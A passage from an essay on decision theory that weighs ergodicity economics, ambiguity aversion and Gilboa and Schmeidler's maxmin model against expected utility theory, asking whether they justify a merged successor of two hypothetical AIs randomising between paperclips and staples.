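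Kendiukhov argued that other kinds of growth, such as wealth that changes by squares or square roots, would give different answers again. He described the agent's preference as one about wealth together with the process that produces it. He granted that counting the process as part of the outcome would restore expected utility "by definition", though he elsewhere calls this kind of redescription empty. Another commenter thought that the axiom that really fails is Completeness. No single transformation suits both a multiplicative gamble and an additive one, so it is unclear how the agent compares the two. Kendiukhov would apply a different transformation to each, but then one gamble is measured as a growth rate and the other in dollars.

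Economists have made similar complaints. According to a comment under *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, some economists wrote a short reply saying that Peters misrepresents their field and that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* argues that the programme is the old method of growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. Unlike Kendiukhov's commenter, it holds that growth optimisation is always incompatible with expected utility theory, which it counts against growth optimisation. Eleven authors replied that the paper rested on two mistakes, and *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* denied that it did.

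Even if Kendiukhov is right, his argument doesn't help the paperclip and staple AIs. Once the process is fixed, his agent maximizes the average of a single function of wealth, so it never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. Its only goal is more wealth, so it has no competing goals that each need a chance.

### Hedging against unknown odds

People who dislike ambiguity come closer to the merged agent, because they can have a reason to toss a coin. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red, with a known chance of one third, than on black. Kendiukhov defends them by arguing that uncertainty about the odds lowers the average growth rate of a bettor's wealth. But for a fixed stake, the growth rate in his formula is linear in the probability of winning, so averaging it over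 the possible urns gives the same rate as using the average probability. His argument that a bettor who knows the odds can choose a better stake is stronger.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a well-known account of this attitude in 1989. Their agent considers a set of possible probabilities and scores each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the urn may contain no black balls and may contain no yellow balls, a bet on either colour scores zero. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, its chance of winning is one third whatever the urn contains, so it prefers the toss to either bet.

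A successor that scores lotteries by the lower of two members' expected utilities has the same mathematical form, with members in place of possible probabilities, but the motives differ. The bettor tosses the coin to hedge against its own ignorance and would stop tossing it if it could count the balls, whereas the two AIs want the toss even though they know the odds. Before they knew which goal would be easier, an equal-weight sum of their utilities already gave each a fair prospect, so they needed the coin only after they found out.

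Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent also keeps ordinary Independence for lotteries with known probabilities. It departs from expected utility only where the probabilities are unknown, so someone can accept ambiguity aversion and still think it irrational to toss a coin between paperclips and staples. But the objection about consistency over time applies to both attitudes. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that the debate has mostly concerned aversion to risk and ambiguity, but that similar considerations apply to fairness. A good defence of resolute choice would therefore help all three, though each still needs its own reason for ranking the policies as it does.
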